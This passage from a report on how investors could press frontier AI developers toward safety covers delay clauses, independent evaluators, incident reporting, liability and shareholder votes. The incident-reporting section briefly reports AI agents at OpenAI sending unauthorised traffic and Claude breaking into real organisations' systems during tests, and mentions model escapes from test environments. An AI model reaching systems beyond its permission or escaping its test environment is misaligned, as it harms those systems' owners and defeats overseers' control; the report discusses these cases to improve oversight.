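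Google had much less influence over Anthropic. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had no votes or board seat, and that Anthropic had arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. Google had a right to advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had similar rights. Most contact between the two companies was technical, and the CMA saw no evidence that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

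So Anthropic's protection came from having several suppliers as well as from its non-voting shares. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, a supplier can have influence without owning shares if the developer depends on it heavily enough. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA takes the same view of distribution agreements. SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic and competes with it, would keep its leverage under a rule that stopped suppliers from owning shares. A better clause would forbid suppliers from cutting, delaying or repricing capacity because of a certified safety delay. None of these reviews examined whether the partnerships made AI models less safe, so they show who has leverage but not how anyone used it to affect safety.

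### Payments that depend on outside tests

An investor could hold back part of its money until an independent evaluator has tested the company's next model. In a short review of four venture firms, Adekoya (2025) suggests linking funding to safety milestones but drafts no terms.

If the company gets paid only when the model passes, it has a strong incentive to look for a lenient evaluator. It would be safer to pay once the evaluator has finished a set list of tests and sent the results to the board, whatever they show. Even then, a company short of cash would press the evaluators to finish quickly, because at an interest rate of 10%, waiting for $10 billion costs about $2.7 million a day.

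Who pays the evaluators matters too. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who can stop a frontier AI developer, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note that the energy company Enron paid its auditor millions before both firms collapsed. They propose that developers pay into a common fund and that an independent body hire the evaluators. They also want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long outsiders took to check it. A widening gap would be a sign that checks are falling behind, although a long review can still be a bad one.

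Companies could link staff pay to safety in a similar way. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers share awards that grow if a company meets its safety goals over three years and shrink if it has accidents. Employees who own shares would then have less reason to want a fast release. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has lost interest in it could easily adjust the score, so the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's trust. It also notes that a researcher whose award pays out in three years won't worry much about harm that appears in ten. Shareholders have shown little enthusiasm for linking pay to safety in other areas. At Meta's 2026 meeting, a proposal on child safety and executive pay got 3.4% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*.

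### Safety directors and incident reports

An investor with a board seat could give it to an AI safety specialist instead of one of its own partners. That would help at Anthropic, where the directors on the safety committee did not come from the field. But the six other directors could outvote the specialist, so the seat would be much more useful if it came with a specific power, such as the OpenAI safety committee's right to halt a release.

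The person also has to be willing to use that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A director who owes their seat to an investor may be similarly reluctant to start a fight that would cost the investor billions.

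Investors could also demand prompt reports of serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or its escape from a test environment. They already negotiate rights to business information. For example, the FTC found that at least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Google got consultation rights at Anthropic through a side letter in October 2022. The CMA first learned of the letter in April 2024, while it was examining Amazon's investment.

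The events at OpenAI in 2026 show how hard such a clause is to write. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some of the AI agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A duty to report "serious" incidents would probably have produced no report for two months. Amazon's contract with OpenAI had a similar weakness, because the two-day period for reporting a "Specified Event" began only when senior managers knew about it. It would be better to start the period when any employee sees a model reach a system it has no permission to use, even though this would produce many trivial reports.

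The full version of these reports should go to an independent body, with a summary for investors. A detailed account of how a model escaped may reveal how the model works, and strategic investors such as Google and Amazon build competing models. According to the FTC, one cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Investors might also keep quiet about bad news that would lower the value of their shares.

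Publishing the summary could also help other AI companies find similar incidents. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have found them much later.

### Limits on investors' gains

OpenAI's old profit caps reduced the reward for extreme gambles, but OpenAI gave them up because it needed money. A profit cap can also miss much of what a strategic investor earns. A cloud company that had reached its cap as a shareholder could still profit from every additional chip the developer rents. An effective cap would therefore have to cover both kinds of income, which cloud companies would be unlikely to accept.

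*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes two kinds of debt that would reward a company for keeping its promises. A company that issues a "corporate social responsibility bond" does not have to repay it if the company meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" pays low interest but turns into shares if the company abandons its mission, which leaves the other shareholders with a smaller share of the company.

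Suppose a developer worth $200 billion borrows $5 billion through this kind of debt at 2% instead of the usual 8%, saving $300 million a year. If it later drops its promise to have outsiders test its models, the debt converts into 5% of its shares, worth $10 billion. Its other shareholders therefore have a good reason to defend the promise. But the lenders would double their money if the company broke it, so they might welcome a breach or invent one. A smaller conversion would reduce that temptation, but it would also reduce the penalty for breaking the promise.

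Few lenders with billions of dollars want to buy the bond, because a buyer gives its money away if everything goes well.

### Making owners pay for harm

An investor could insist that a developer insure itself against harm to outsiders. The insurer would then have a reason to inspect the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues want insurers to refuse cover to developers without independent supervision. This could work for accidents small enough for insurers to cover in full.

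Large shareholders could also promise to contribute if the company cannot fully compensate its victims. If an accident caused $50 billion of harm and the company could pay only $40 billion, a shareholder with 15% would owe $1.5 billion of the remaining $10 billion. Every large investor would then have a reason to ask about safety tests before paying for the next model.

Investors would try to avoid the bill, perhaps by holding their shares through a subsidiary with no other assets, so the promise would need a guarantee from the parent company. Amazon or Google could easily afford one, but a venture fund that has already paid out its profits to its own investors could not. The rule might drive out smaller investors and leave developers more dependent on the largest ones.

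### What investors could ask for now

Most of these terms would take months to negotiate. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that investors start by asking every developer they invest in three questions. Who inside the company can stop a model, and who answers for approving it? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

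They would accept an answer only if it included a named person, a date, a verifiable number, and either a stop that the company has used or tested or an admission that it hasn't. By this standard, OpenAI's answer to the first question is better than one might expect. Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee's two requests for delays provides a name, a number and an example of the committee using its power, but no dates.

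Investors would then publish which companies had answered, and vote accordingly. Rosenbacke and colleagues think pension fund managers would take this seriously, because a trustee who ignored a publicly identified risk could not later claim that nobody knew. That may be optimistic, since a fund could note the risk in its annual report and keep the shares. But asking the questions takes almost no effort, and a developer can answer them without revealing technical secrets or slowing down.

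Later, investors, insurers and cloud companies would provide funding, insurance and computing capacity only to AI companies that accept independent supervision. The supervisor could halt a training run or a release, which outside evaluators generally cannot do. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they might benefit if companies took their advice.

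### How shareholders have voted

Shareholders have so far asked for much less than this, and most have voted against even those requests. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that average support for AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Part of the fall reflects a wider but much smaller decline. Among Silicon Valley's 150 largest public companies, average support for all shareholder proposals fell from 20.4% to 18.0% in 2025, according to Fenwick's *2025 Proxy Results* (2025).

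The table combines Glass Lewis's figures with two 2025 results at Alphabet. The percentage for the advertising proposal comes from the investor network PRI, and the figure for the discrimination proposal comes from vote counts in TechGraph.

| Company and year | What the resolution asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | An independent study of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% |
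| Alphabet, 2025 | Action on possible discrimination by generative AI | 0.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on the risks of improper data use in AI | 12.3% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | 3.7% |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on the risks of improper data use in AI | 10.2% |
| Meta, 2026 | A plan for meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 6.9% |
| Amazon, 2026 | A plan for meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 18.4% |
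| Amazon, 2026 | A council of workers to advise on AI | 0.001% |

None of these resolutions asked a company to delay a dangerous model or to let an outsider stop one. The most popular one was about electricity. Andrea Ranger of Trillium Asset Management told Insurance Journal (2026) that the technology companies risked undermining their climate commitments in the AI race. The companies replied that they already disclosed enough.

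Because founders hold extra votes, the totals understate other shareholders' support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that a proposal to give every share one vote, which got 31%, would have won 96% without the shares that carry ten votes each. If the holders of those shares also opposed the AI resolutions, the same adjustment would raise support for the data proposal from 12.3% to about 38%, but for the audit committee proposal only from 3.7% to about 11%. At Meta, Zuckerberg controlled 60.8% of the votes, so if he voted against the data proposal, at least a quarter of the other votes cast were in favour.

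Founder control only partly explains why these proposals failed, because nobody holds a majority at Amazon and its shareholders still rejected every one. The large fund managers could have made a difference there. In theory, universal owners should worry about catastrophic risk. Their votes give little sign that they do, but they had few chances to show it in these votes. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and that some may have considered Alphabet's audit committee too busy to take on AI. The proposal, published in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, concerned AI risks to the human rights of users and others, an unusual task for a committee whose members are chosen mainly to check accounts.

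Some proposals never reach a vote. In 2025, Amazon asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to let it exclude twelve proposals, and the regulator agreed to five. The regulator stopped reviewing such requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals Amazon opposed in 2026 appeared on the ballot.

Anthropic's new public shareholders could propose their own resolutions, but the founders have enough votes to defeat them. OpenAI's investors have no public meeting where they could propose one.

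### Investors who care about safety

Some investors have backed AI developers partly because they worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. By October 2026, the company had raised $141 billion, more than a thousand times as much. An investor like Tallinn has the most leverage at the beginning, when founders are still writing the charter and $124 million is a large sum for the company. Later rounds are too large for any individual to set the terms.

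Venture funds have disclosed less. Adekoya reviewed firms including Sequoia Capital, Kleiner Perkins, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, and found that few had an explicit public policy on AI safety. The review relied on public material, so it could have missed private conditions. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, which raised $1 billion and says its mission is to develop superintelligence safely. But Andreessen Horowitz also helped found the super PAC that opposes stricter AI laws. Funding a company with a stated safety mission commits an investor to very little unless the contract sets out what happens when safety costs money.

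### Would companies just find other investors?

The strongest practical objection to binding terms is that developers can take money from investors who don't require them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that investors who dismiss the danger may prefer less careful companies with higher returns, and that only some of the wealthy investors startups rely on will put social goals first. If careful investors demand too much, they could end up with no stake in any leading developer, and the industry would be no safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that had already agreed to the terms could also restructure or move the work to a country the contract does not cover.

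The objection is weaker for terms that developers want themselves. A delay clause protects the company from its investors, so a company that takes safety seriously should want one. The cost may also be modest. Suppose an investor with $10 billion at stake expects a one-in-five chance of a full 180-day delay. At 10% a year, the delay would cost the investor about $500 million, so the expected cost is about $100 million, or 1% of the investment. The company could compensate the investor with a 1% discount on its shares. The cost would be much higher if a rival could take the company's customers during the delay.

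Few investors can supply the sums involved, so developers would also find it harder to escape their terms. If Amazon and Nvidia, which have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, insisted on the same safety terms at each, the terms would not put either developer at a disadvantage to the other. But competition authorities might object to large technology companies agreeing on terms together. And a successful developer can raise the money from the public instead, as Anthropic's listing has shown.

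Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the strictest terms, such as an outsider's power to stop a training run, should take effect only once a set number of developers have signed. A developer could then agree without fear of being the only one to slow down. They also expect careful developers to win customers, because a hospital or bank can adopt AI faster if it can show who checked the system. This is more plausible for errors in a diagnosis or a loan decision than for catastrophic risks, which customers can hardly judge.

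None of these replies addresses Google and Meta, which could pay for much of their AI work without any outside investor's consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that contracts "will not hold the unwilling" and that lasting oversight will need licensing, compulsory reporting and penalties set by law. They think contracts can give everyone some practice in the meantime.
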